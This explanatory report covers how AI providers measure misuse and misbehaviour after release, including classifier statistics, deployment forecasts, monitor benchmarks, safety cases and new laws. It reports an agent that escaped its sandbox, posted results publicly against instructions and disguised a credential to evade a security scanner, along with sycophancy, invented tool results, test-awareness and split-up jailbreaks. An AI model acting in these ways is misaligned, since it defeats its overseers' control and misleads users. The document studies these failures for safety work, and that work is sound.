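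People can't label hundreds of thousands of conversations, so providers use classifiers, which make mistakes. If q is the share that the classifier labels harmful, R its recall and F its false-positive rate, the corrected prevalence is (q − F) / (R − F). For a classifier with 80% recall that labels 0.15% of cases harmful, the answer depends almost entirely on F:

| False-positive rate | Corrected prevalence |
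|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.175% |
| 0.05% | 0.125% |
| 0.10% | 0.063% |
| 0.14% | 0.013% |

To show with 95% confidence that F is no higher than 0.01%, the provider would need about 30,000 harmless examples with no false alarms.

A sample with no failures only sets an upper limit on the failure rate. If reviewers find no failures in 10,000 conversations, the true rate could still be 0.03%, because at that rate there is a 5% chance of drawing 10,000 clean ones (0.9997^10,000). A rate of 0.03% would mean 30,000 failures in 100 million conversations. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size, so ruling out a rate of one in ten million would take a clean sample of 30 million. These figures assume that reviewers recognise every failure they read. If they recognise only 80%, the upper limit for 10,000 conversations rises to almost 0.04%.

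OpenAI has applied similar reasoning to kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has thought to look for. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) assumed that at most ten new kinds existed and that their automated audit would notice any kind that appeared at least ten times. With about 700,000 conversations, they could then rule out any new kind with a rate above 0.00286%, which is 20 appearances on average. The weak point is the assumption that the audit would notice ten examples, because their evidence for it comes from one fairly common behaviour.

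### What social media companies measured

Social media companies faced this problem first. For years they published how many posts they had removed, which didn't show how many they had missed. Facebook then began to estimate prevalence by sampling views of content and having reviewers label what people had seen. It estimated that hate speech accounted for 10 to 11 of every 10,000 views in the third quarter of 2020. YouTube uses a similar measure, the *violative view rate*, which is the share of views that go to videos that break its rules. In 2021 it reported a rate of 0.16 to 0.18% for the end of 2020.

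Critics object that the company writes the rules that define a violation, so the rate can fall because the company relaxed a rule. An average over all views can also hide a small group of users who see a lot of harmful material, and it gives a crude insult the same weight as a video of a murder. Outsiders can't repeat the measurement without the data.

All of this applies to AI providers too. They also have to choose whether to measure a harm as a share of messages, conversations or weekly users, and these shares can differ several-fold.

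### OpenAI's mental-health estimates

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated how many people showed signs of serious distress while using ChatGPT. The last column is based on the figure of more than 800 million weekly users given in Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users, out of 800 million |
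|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, including implicit signs of suicidal thoughts | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so the counts can't be added. OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of each kind of conversation, had outside clinicians review them, and searched ChatGPT traffic for conversations that fit. It published no confidence intervals, sample sizes or error rates for its detection system. It acknowledged that useful recall requires accepting some false positives, and that the estimates "may change materially" as its methods and users change.

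False positives could account for a lot of these totals. Suppose the system checks each message separately and wrongly flags one harmless message in 100,000, which would be excellent by the standards of published classifiers. A person who sends 50 messages a week would then have a 0.05% chance of being wrongly flagged that week, a third of the 0.15% that OpenAI reported for suicidal planning. The totals could also be too low, because people in distress often hint at it without saying so, and a system that looks for explicit signs will miss them. The figures are good enough to show that a very large number of people are affected, but too imprecise to distinguish 400,000 from 2 million.

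OpenAI also estimated that an update to GPT-5 had reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65 to 80% in these areas. In harder tests, clinicians found 39 to 52% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with each other on 71 to 77% of ratings, so any such rate reflects some disagreement about what counts as a good answer. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that error rates on these tests don't represent ordinary traffic, because OpenAI built the tests from cases its models handled badly.

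ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the 0.15% rate had stayed the same, that would be more than 1.35 million people. Williams and colleagues provided a more informative update by measuring how often the model responded badly, rather than how many users were in distress.

### Forecasting rates before release

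Williams and colleagues wanted to predict how a model would misbehave before anyone used it. They took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last response and had the new model write a replacement. Another model checked the replacements for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they ran the same checks on the new model's real traffic. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations, leaving out business accounts, temporary chats and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models.

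These are some of the results for GPT-5.4 Thinking, in cases per 100,000 responses:

| Behaviour | Previous model, observed | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Encouraging harmful emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
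| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for invented tool results was very accurate. The forecast for emotional dependence was wrong in both direction and size, only months after OpenAI had announced that it would test for this problem before releases. Calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had looked something up, was 21 times as common as forecast.

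OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts of behaviour rates were off by a median factor of 1.5 across several releases. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming that rates would stay the same as in the previous model, but they beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 cases where rates changed by at least half. Williams and colleagues trace most of the large errors to differences between their test system and the real service. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the service, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

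Replaying real conversations also makes tests harder for models to recognize. Models can often tell when they are being tested, and may behave better as a result. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with nearly all conventional tests.

The method can't measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, which leaves out the failures that would do the most damage.

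### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a way to estimate the chance of harmful answers from tests in which none occur. A model's answers to the same question vary, so a question it refuses once may still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer on another attempt. The paper calls this chance the question's *elicitation probability*. It might be one in a million for one question and one in ten thousand for another, and a developer can measure the difference even if neither question produces a harmful answer during the test.

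The researchers rank the questions by elicitation probability, p, and convert each p into a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record events such as floods, suggests that the highest scores should rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of questions. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to the number of questions in the real deployment.

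Suppose the worst question in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.0001%, and the worst in 1,000 has 0.01%. A line through those two invented points gives these forecasts:

| Number of questions | Elicitation probability of the worst one |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

A developer who tested 1,000 questions and saw no failures would therefore have reason to expect trouble at a million.

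Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances, using Claude models. When they forecast the worst of 90,000 questions from a sample of 900, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, 72% were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. Forecasts that are too low are worse for a developer than forecasts that are too high. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

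The approach assumes that the test questions resemble the real ones, which is often false because attackers adapt and customers find new uses. The deployments in the experiments were also at most a thousand times the size of the test, while a popular service handles billions of questions a day. The researchers suggest using the method on live traffic, where a provider could track the highest elicitation probability seen so far and forecast how long the deployment would remain low-risk. This would avoid some of the mismatch, because the sample would come from current users.

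Measuring a small probability by repeated sampling takes thousands of attempts per question. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces this by a factor of 10 to 20. Its method alters the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version, collects harmful answers from that version, and weights each one to correct for the change. An answer with a 10% chance in the unsafe version and a 0.01% chance in the original counts as a thousandth of a case. With this method, about 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability near one in 10,000.

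*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that deliberately causing many severe failures can be dangerous, even in a test. It proposes training the model so that a small sample forecasts its worst failures more accurately, and reports little or no loss of safety or performance. This could make other safeguards easier to plan, but someone still has to prevent the failures. Research on rare failures is growing quickly, and *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) lists about ten recent methods, all of which still require choosing the right behaviour to measure.

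### The GPT-4o sycophancy rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The update also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

Before release, the new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests. People also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company launched the update because of the users' reactions.

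The A/B test measured approval, which flattery tends to win. A larger test would only have measured approval more precisely. Training had the same problem, because the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. In its first public explanation, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

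OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday OpenAI began a full rollback to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. This is fast for a service of that size and was possible only because OpenAI still had a previous version ready to run.

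Afterwards OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and said it would treat problems of personality, deception and reliability as reasons to block a release, even when the metrics are good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and planned a trial phase for volunteers. Letting a tester's doubts block a launch was probably the most useful change, because there won't be a test for the next unexpected fault, just as there wasn't for sycophancy.

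### Agents and sequences of actions

Measuring single responses works poorly for agents. If an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing something seriously wrong at each step, it has about a 5% chance of doing so at least once in a 500-step task. Some failures also consist of several steps that each look acceptable on their own.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes both problems, which arose when staff began using an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. In one task, the model was supposed to report its results only on the company's internal chat. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its *sandbox*, the restricted environment meant to keep it off the open internet, and then posted the results on a public website, where the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on had told participants to post. In another task,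 it disguised a credential to get past a security scanner while trying to obtain other systems' private solutions.

OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and built a monitor that reads the agent's whole sequence of actions to infer its goal. When the monitor detects signs that the agent is getting around a restriction, it can stop the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

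To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. That judgement is questionable because, in one of the missed cases, the model issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop, and the command failed only because it timed out. The replay also used incidents that the designers already knew about, so it provides little evidence of how well the safeguards would catch new kinds of misbehaviour.

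OpenAI then restored limited access, and reported in July 2026 that it had seen no serious attempts to get around the safeguards in the several weeks since. Without the number of sessions, outsiders can't calculate how high the rate could still be. By the same rule as before, 1,000 clean sessions would still be consistent with a rate as high as 0.3%.

Pausing the model couldn't undo what it had already done. OpenAI quickly closed the public submission, but other participants had seen it and used the technique in a series of record-setting entries. Those entries were harmless, but stolen data would have spread in the same way. A rollback affects only future sessions, so the provider has to stop an agent's harmful action before it finishes.

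### Why Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after releasing them, and restored general access to Fable on 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the withdrawal to a US government order. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software weaknesses and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

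In its account, Anthropic doesn't cite any signal from its own monitoring as a cause. Monitoring could have helped settle the dispute, though. Anthropic had been storing Fable conversations since the launch, so it could have searched them for the technique and published how many accounts had used it. Instead, it pointed out that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration.

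In a statement reproduced in Market Realist's *Why Was 'Fable 5' Banned?*, Anthropic objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over "a narrow potential jailbreak". It said that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but the point is sound because someone finds a narrow jailbreak for nearly every model. Finding one therefore can't by itself justify withdrawal.

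The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often, and the less capable Opus 4.8 now answers those requests for Fable's users. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Severity would depend on how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. The draft doesn't include how often people are already using the jailbreak, which a provider could check in its logs.

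### Whether a number should trigger withdrawal

In its accounts of the GPT-4o rollback and the pause in using its long-running model, OpenAI gives no rate or count that triggered either decision. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also gives none for the tighter controls it describes. OpenAI ties those controls to its agents' attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and to early evidence that an upcoming model might reach a critical level of hacking ability. A provider could instead announce in advance that it will withdraw a model if, for example, the rate at which it gives unsafe help with self-harm doubles.

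The case for fixing a number beforehand is that a company deciding under pressure tends to find reasons to keep its product running. In April 2025 OpenAI's testers had doubts but its users responded well, and OpenAI went with the users' response. A number fixed beforehand is harder to argue away, and outsiders can see whether the company kept its word. It might also have helped Anthropic in June, since a government is more likely to leave the decision to a company that has a clear public standard.

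One difficulty is that chance alone can set off the trigger, even when the model hasn't changed. At the rate observed for GPT-5.4, a weekly sample of 100,000 responses would contain an average of 3.7 cases of unsafe help with self-harm. In about 3.5% of weeks it would contain eight or more, over twice the average, so the trigger would go off almost twice a year. A sample of 700,000 would almost never produce a false alarm this way. But Williams and colleagues also found that misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than they changed between models, and a larger sample doesn't remove real variation in what users ask.

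Withdrawing a model also means replacing it with another. When GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-5.1, hateful content fell from 38.0 to 17.8 cases per 100,000 responses, while disallowed sexual content rose from 53.0 to 88.7. A withdrawal trigger based on sexual content could have returned users to GPT-5.1, which produced about twice as much hateful content. The provider therefore has to compare the two models across every kind of harm instead of relying on a single number.

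A company can also meet a numerical target by changing how it measures. OpenAI has good reasons to refine its definitions of emotional reliance, but each refinement could move the rate above or below a fixed trigger. Tracking rates would not have caught the sandbox escape, because nobody was counting such escapes until one happened.

An automatic withdrawal rule would therefore be a mistake for most harms. Instead, if the rate crosses a published level in a large enough sample, the provider should have a few days to withdraw the model, restrict it or explain publicly why it is doing neither. If the provider changes its definition of misbehavior, it should also keep measuring the rate under the old one, so that a change in measurement can't hide a change in the model. For the gravest failures, such as an agent breaking out of its sandbox, one confirmed case should be enough to pause the model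 while staff investigate.

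## Testing whether the safeguards work

Because missed misuse produces no alert, a provider has to test its safeguards on misuse that it already knows about.

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) recommends that developers do this in five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, against which attackers and under what assumptions. "Users may not carry out cyberattacks" is only a rule for users. "The safeguards must prevent users from carrying out cyberattacks" is a requirement that a test can show to be unmet.
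2. Describe the safeguards. *System safeguards* stop people who have access from getting harmful help, *access safeguards* keep attackers out altogether, and *maintenance safeguards* keep the other two effective over time. A single-conversation monitor belongs to the first group and an account closure to the second.
3. Gather evidence, for instance from testers who attack the system, and have outsiders collect or check some of it.
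4. Plan to repeat the tests, since new jailbreaks will appear after release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and let outsiders criticise the reasoning.

These steps don't specify how good a result has to be. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes choosing metrics and thresholds as a remaining challenge.

### A test plan for aggregate monitoring

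The provider should first specify the harm and the attacker, for example a criminal group with $10,000 and 50 accounts that wants to steal a company's data. If the theft takes an afternoon, a monitor that detects the group the next morning has failed, though the same delay might be acceptable for spam.

Testers then carry out complete attacks on simulated targets, from accounts mixed in with real or realistic traffic. The staff who review flags shouldn't know which accounts belong to testers, but someone else must know, so that no test is reported to the police. Testing only a few attacks gives an imprecise estimate of recall. If the monitor catches 40 of 50, its measured recall is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 66% to 90%. Replaying the same attacks in fresh samples of harmless traffic, as Brown and colleagues did with the cross-account monitor, shows how much the traffic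 affects the result, but it doesn't add new attacks.

Before scoring the attacks, the provider sets the monitor's threshold on separate harmless conversations to reach a chosen false-positive rate. Without this step, a monitor could get perfect recall by flagging everyone.

The next measures are recall, which is the share of attacks caught, and time to detection. Suppose a monitor catches 10 of 50 attacks after two steps each and misses the other 40, which run for 40 steps each. Its average time to detection is two steps if the provider counts only the caught attacks. Brown and colleagues count a missed attack at its full length, which raises the average to 32.4 steps. This is much less misleading, but it scores missing a short attack as better than catching a long one late, so the provider still has to report recall separately.

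Finally, the provider measures its response to a flag, because measuring detection alone would miss how much an agent does before its account is closed and how soon it can return. If an agent works at ten steps an hour, the monitor flags it after ten steps, and staff close the account six hours later, the agent has completed 70 steps. Testers should also try to open a new account after the closure. If they can do so within an hour and the provider doesn't link it to the old one, the agent loses at most one hour in eight.

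### A benchmark for covert misuse

Davis Brown, who led the work on the cross-account monitor, argued in an earlier paper that existing misuse tests were too easy. Weak models without safeguards could already answer many of the questions, so a strong model added little. In harder tests, the strong models often didn't refuse, so the safeguards had nothing to catch.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, generated 4,800 candidate questions and kept only those that met three conditions. Several capable models had to agree on the answer, a safety-trained Claude model had to refuse the question, and weaker models had to get it wrong in at least four of five attempts. Only 50 biology questions met all three conditions, along with some on cybersecurity.

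The benchmark measures *uplift*, the share of questions an attacker gets right with a strong model's help minus the share a weak model gets right alone. GPT-5 got 1.3% of the biology questions right when the researchers asked them directly, because it refused nearly all of them. When a weak model sent GPT-5 harmless-looking parts of each question and combined the answers, the share of questions answered correctly rose to 50.6%. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that share rose from 3% to 46%.

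The comparison shows that a lot of help can still be available even when the refusal rate is high. The scores don't show that half of all biological attacks would succeed, though. The questions are multiple choice, so guessing gets some of them right, and the "correct" answer is the one on which the models agreed.

The researchers also tested how well different monitors detect the split-up questions. They measured this with *AUC*, the chance that a monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

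| Monitor | What it reads | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, as published | One prompt | 0.60 |
| Llama Guard 3, trained on these attacks | One prompt | 0.76 |
| Llama Guard 3, trained on these attacks | A user's most suspicious prompts | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 70B, a larger model | A user's most suspicious prompts | 0.86 |

Reading up to 30 of a user's most suspicious prompts together clearly helps, especially with a larger model. But precision fell as the harmless share of a user's prompts grew, and false positives still rose considerably for every monitor tested. The test also assumes that the provider can trace all the prompts to one user. Each "user" was a random selection of prompts, so the test had none of the order and timing of a real campaign.

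### Scoring when a flag arrives

AUC doesn't depend on when a monitor raises its first flag. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) also scores the timing. The benchmark, published in October 2026, contains about 6,200 conversations in which an AI agent uses software tools. In some, a user splits a harmful task into three to 13 requests. Others involve *prompt injection*, in which a tool returns text with hidden instructions, such as an email that tells the agent to send money. Each task stays within one conversation, so the benchmark doesn't test cross-account monitors.

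A flag counts as timely if it falls between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and the action that completes the attacker's goal. In one 72-message example, the agent drafts a phishing email, commits at message 25 to sending it, and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A first flag before message 25 is early and one after message 68 is late, and neither gets credit.

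The researchers compared 17 monitor configurations, 14 of them general models with different instructions and three based on ready-made safety classifiers. These are four of the results with Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, at a false-positive rate of at most 10%:

| What the monitor judges | Split-up tasks: flagged / timely | Prompt injection: flagged / timely |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current action, seen alone | 78% / 33% | 82% / 62% |
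| The intent of the whole conversation | 96% / 17% | No usable threshold |
| The agent's current action, seen in context | 94% / 43% | 99.7% / 95% |
| Suspicious quotes that another model call picked out | 93% / 50% | 99.5% / 90% |

The monitor that judged the whole conversation failed on prompt injection because it reacted to malicious instructions even in harmless conversations, where the agent had ignored them. A provider that tested this monitor only on split-up tasks would have considered it excellent.

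On split-up tasks, the low timing scores came almost entirely from early flags. Of the 21 the researchers examined, 18 concerned preparation, such as drafting a forged document. Two more came after the agent had already done something harmful, so the label had been placed too late. Only one was clearly a mistake. A provider trying to stop an attack will often welcome a flag during preparation, so the timing score makes these monitors look worse than they are. An early flag is a drawback, though, if the provider uses it to stop an agent that might still have turned out to be doing legitimate work.

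The benchmark also includes conversations in which the agent refuses at the point where it would first have done harm. Monitors that judged actions flagged 28–48% of these conversations with most models, and the whole-conversation monitor usually flagged over 80%. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false positives because the agent did nothing harmful. For a provider looking for malicious customers, however, the flags can be correct, because a refused attack is still evidence against the person who attempted it.

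The timing scores in the table are also too high, because the researchers picked the threshold with the best timing score on the same conversations they reported. When they set thresholds on separate harmless conversations instead, the timing scores on split-up tasks fell by about 12 percentage points on average. Averaged over 500 random splits of the data, the monitor that saw actions in context fell from 43% to 26%, below the simpler monitor that saw each action alone, which stayed at 33%. The share of harmful conversations flagged and the timing scores for prompt injection hardly changed.

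The first three monitors in the table gave so many harmless conversations the highest possible score that they had no usable threshold at a 2% limit in five of their six tests. That limit would still be too loose for a large provider.

### Turning test results into an estimate of risk

A safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) has to connect test results to harm, because a recall of 80% doesn't tell a provider whether its model is safe enough to release. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) wrote one for an imaginary developer whose model could help a novice cause large-scale harm. They define a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

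The developer claims that its model adds no more than a set amount of expected harm. To support this, it pays testers to get answers to harmful requests chosen by experts, and records how long they take. It tells testers when it would have closed an account and adds a time penalty, rather than closing the account, because that would interrupt the search for jailbreaks. A second team works out the penalty by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks.

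The calculation then has four steps:

1. Experts estimate the number of attempts a year (a), the damage from each success (D), and how long attackers are willing to spend.
2. They estimate the chance of success after t days without the model, p_none(t), and with an unprotected model, p_pre(t).
3. If attackers make Q useful requests a day and need E(r) extra days to get r answers past the safeguards, the protected model's curve is p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q). The attacker makes the same progress as before, but more slowly.
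4. The yearly risk is a × D × the average chance of success over all attackers. The model's uplift is this risk with the protected model minus the risk without any model.

The paper's formula for the risk without a model contains p_pre where p_none belongs. This looks like a misprint, since the paper defines p_none for that purpose.

Suppose attackers make one request a day and the safeguards add two days to each. Work that took 30 days then takes 90. These are invented figures for the chance of success:

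| Days the attacker will spend | Share of attackers | No model | Unprotected model | Protected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 90 | 30% | 0.1% | 5% | 1% |
| 180 | 20% | 1% | 10% | 3% |
| Average | | 0.23% | 4.0% | 0.9% |

With 100 attempts a year, the developer would expect 0.23 successful attacks without the model, 4 with the unprotected model and 0.9 with the protected one. The safeguards reduce the uplift by about 82%, from 3.77 successful attacks a year to 0.67.

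This result depends heavily on how much time attackers lose when an account is closed. Suppose one of the two extra days comes from account closures, but real attackers can buy replacement accounts in minutes. If the unprotected model gives a 2% chance of success after 45 days, the expected number of successful attacks rises to 1.6 and the uplift roughly doubles. Clymer and colleagues rely on expert judgement for illegal ways of getting accounts, because testers can't use them, so there is no direct evidence for one of the most important numbers.

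The model also assumes that attackers gain nothing from making more than a fixed number of requests a day. This may be true for someone who spends most of the day in a laboratory, but an agent searching for software flaws can benefit from thousands, so the estimate would be too low for such attacks. It would also be too low for harms that take a few days or a few requests, because the model assigns no chance of success to anyone who spends less than two weeks. The researchers leave fast attacks as an open problem.

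Another weak point is the response time. The developer promises to fix its safeguards, or restrict access, within a month of finding that the risk is rising. The researchers simulated a jailbreak that suddenly made all the safeguards useless, and the risk took three months to reach the limit. If the developer needs the full month to respond, it has two months to discover the jailbreak. If attackers share it privately for ten weeks before the developer notices, the risk will reach the limit before the response is complete, even though the developer kept its promise. The three months come from example settings, and a faster attack would shorten them.

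The formula also underestimates risk when safeguards are very strong. If the safeguards added ten days to every request, the formula would give an attacker with 180 days almost no chance of success, even though the same attacker has a 1% chance without the model. A real attacker would stop using the model, so the protected curve should never fall below the curve for no model. Otherwise, the developer could wrongly conclude that releasing the model prevents attacks.

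Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", and several claims in the safety case are supported only by expert assessment, so there is little reason to trust the final number. The calculation is still useful because a developer can change one assumption at a time and see which ones change the conclusion about whether the model is safe to release.

### Which way the errors point

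A flaw in a test can make a monitor look more or less effective than it is. A provider can more easily tolerate a flaw that understates its safeguards' effectiveness than one that overstates it.

| Flaw in the test | Usual effect |
|---|---|
| Harmless traffic leaves out professionals who do similar work | Too few false alarms, so the monitor looks too good |
| All the harmless traffic is about dangerous subjects | Too many false alarms, so the monitor looks too bad |
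| Harm is more common than in real traffic | Precision looks too good |
| There are too few harmless cases | Error in either direction, but zero false alarms look too good |
| The tester picks the threshold on the test data | The monitor looks too good |
| Testers have less skill, time or motivation than attackers | The safeguards look too good |
| Testers know more about the monitor than attackers do | The safeguards look too bad |
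| One refusal counts as catching a whole attack | Recall looks too good |
| The provider counts only the cases it detected | Recall looks too good |

Artificial conversations can also contain accidental clues. In the October 2026 benchmark, Gemma wrote all the agent's messages and simulated its tools, and it was given the attacker's goal when it wrote the split-up tasks. Pramod and colleagues rewrote 50 harmful conversations without giving Gemma the goal, and one monitor distinguished them from harmless ones almost as well as before (an AUC of 0.881 instead of 0.885). Clues that came from giving Gemma the goal are therefore unlikely, but the test doesn't rule out other kinds.

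A test needs many harmless cases to measure a low false-positive rate. The same benchmark used 525 harmless conversations to evaluate monitors on split-up tasks. One false alarm among them is a rate of 0.19%, and even with no false alarms, the true rate could be almost 0.6%. A provider can't use a test this small to determine whether its monitor meets a limit of 0.05%.

Even if 20 testers all fail to get past the safeguards, as many as 14% of equally skilled people might still succeed. Real attackers may also have more relevant knowledge than the testers. In comments on US guidance, the digital rights group CDT (2024) recommended that teams include subject experts, learn common ways around safeguards and work in realistic deployment conditions. To keep testers motivated, Clymer and colleagues propose paying them bonuses for success and excluding anyone with shares in the developer, who could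 lose money by finding a serious flaw.

The last flaw in the table is the hardest to fix because the provider needs evidence from outside its own monitor. CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, argues that developers should supplement testers' attacks with efforts to detect misuse where it does damage, such as on the websites and networks that attackers target. Reports of such misuse could also help a provider estimate how many cases its monitor missed.

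Suppose the provider's monitor finds 40 campaigns, victims report 20, and 10 appear on both lists. The monitor found half of the campaigns that victims reported. If it also found half of the rest, its recall is 50% and there were about 80 campaigns in total (40 × 20 / 10). This estimate assumes that the two lists are independent. If careless attackers are easier for both the monitor and the victims to notice, the lists will overlap more than they would by chance, and the monitor's recall will look better than it is. The method also requires victims to have enough evidence to connect an attack to a particular model.

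### What threat reports can show

Unlike benchmarks, companies' threat reports describe real attackers. They can show that a kind of misuse has happened, how its operators organised their work, and that the provider detected at least one case. This information is useful for designing tests. For example, Brown and colleagues recount a report of people who used models to apply for remote jobs under false identities, making separate requests for cover letters and interview answers. A provider could plant a similar campaign in its own traffic to test its safeguards.

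Threat reports can't show what share of misuse a company detects, because they list only the cases it found and chose to publish. They are also weak evidence of trends. If a company reports 20 operations one year and 40 the next, misuse may have doubled, or the company may have hired more investigators. These counts also don't show whether bans work, because a group that returns undetected looks the same as one that gave up.

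A report of no misuse has the same weakness. Anthropic's finding of no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos is encouraging, but if three campaigns had taken place and the company had a 50% chance of detecting each, it would still have had a one-in-eight chance of finding none. The finding would be far more informative alongside the results of planted attacks on the same models.

Some cases of misuse become public for reasons unrelated to monitoring. In January 2025 a man detonated a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel, killing one person and injuring seven. He had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, according to news reports that Brown and colleagues cite. Providers should include such cases in their threat reports and say whether they learned of each one from a monitor, a tip, another company or a victim. If they learned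 of most serious cases from outside sources, readers would have good reason to doubt the monitor, even if it had caught many cases.

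## Meeting legal duties and letting outsiders check

Providers choose what goes into a threat report. New laws in Europe and three US states limit that choice by requiring developers of the largest models to report serious incidents, explain how they manage risk and, in Illinois, pay for an outside audit. But none of these laws specifies how providers must monitor their traffic or what share of misuse they must catch.

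### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses such a risk. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to assess and reduce these risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to fine them in August 2026.

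The act gives few details. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) supplies them in a safety chapter that companies can sign voluntarily and follow to show that they comply with the act. Signatories must carry out "appropriate" monitoring for as long as a model is on the market. The code lists eleven example methods, including user feedback, bug bounties, privacy-preserving analysis of logs, and searches of public forums and known malware for signs of use. Companies must take the list into account but don't have to use any particular method.

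Companies also set their own limits. Under the code, they define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, and they may release a model only if they judge the risk acceptable. If a company later finds the risk unacceptable, it must take appropriate measures, which can include withdrawing the model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that setting the criteria in advance stops a company from relaxing them just before a release. But this protection is fairly weak, because the company can update its framework as long as it records what changed and why.

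California was the first US state to pass such a law. Its *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to "critical safety incidents", but the company can choose its own methods.

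New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 use much the same definitions and structure, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). These are the main duties:

| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
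| Monitoring after release | "Appropriate" monitoring, with examples | Whatever the developer's framework promises | Similar to California | Similar to California |
| First incident report | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
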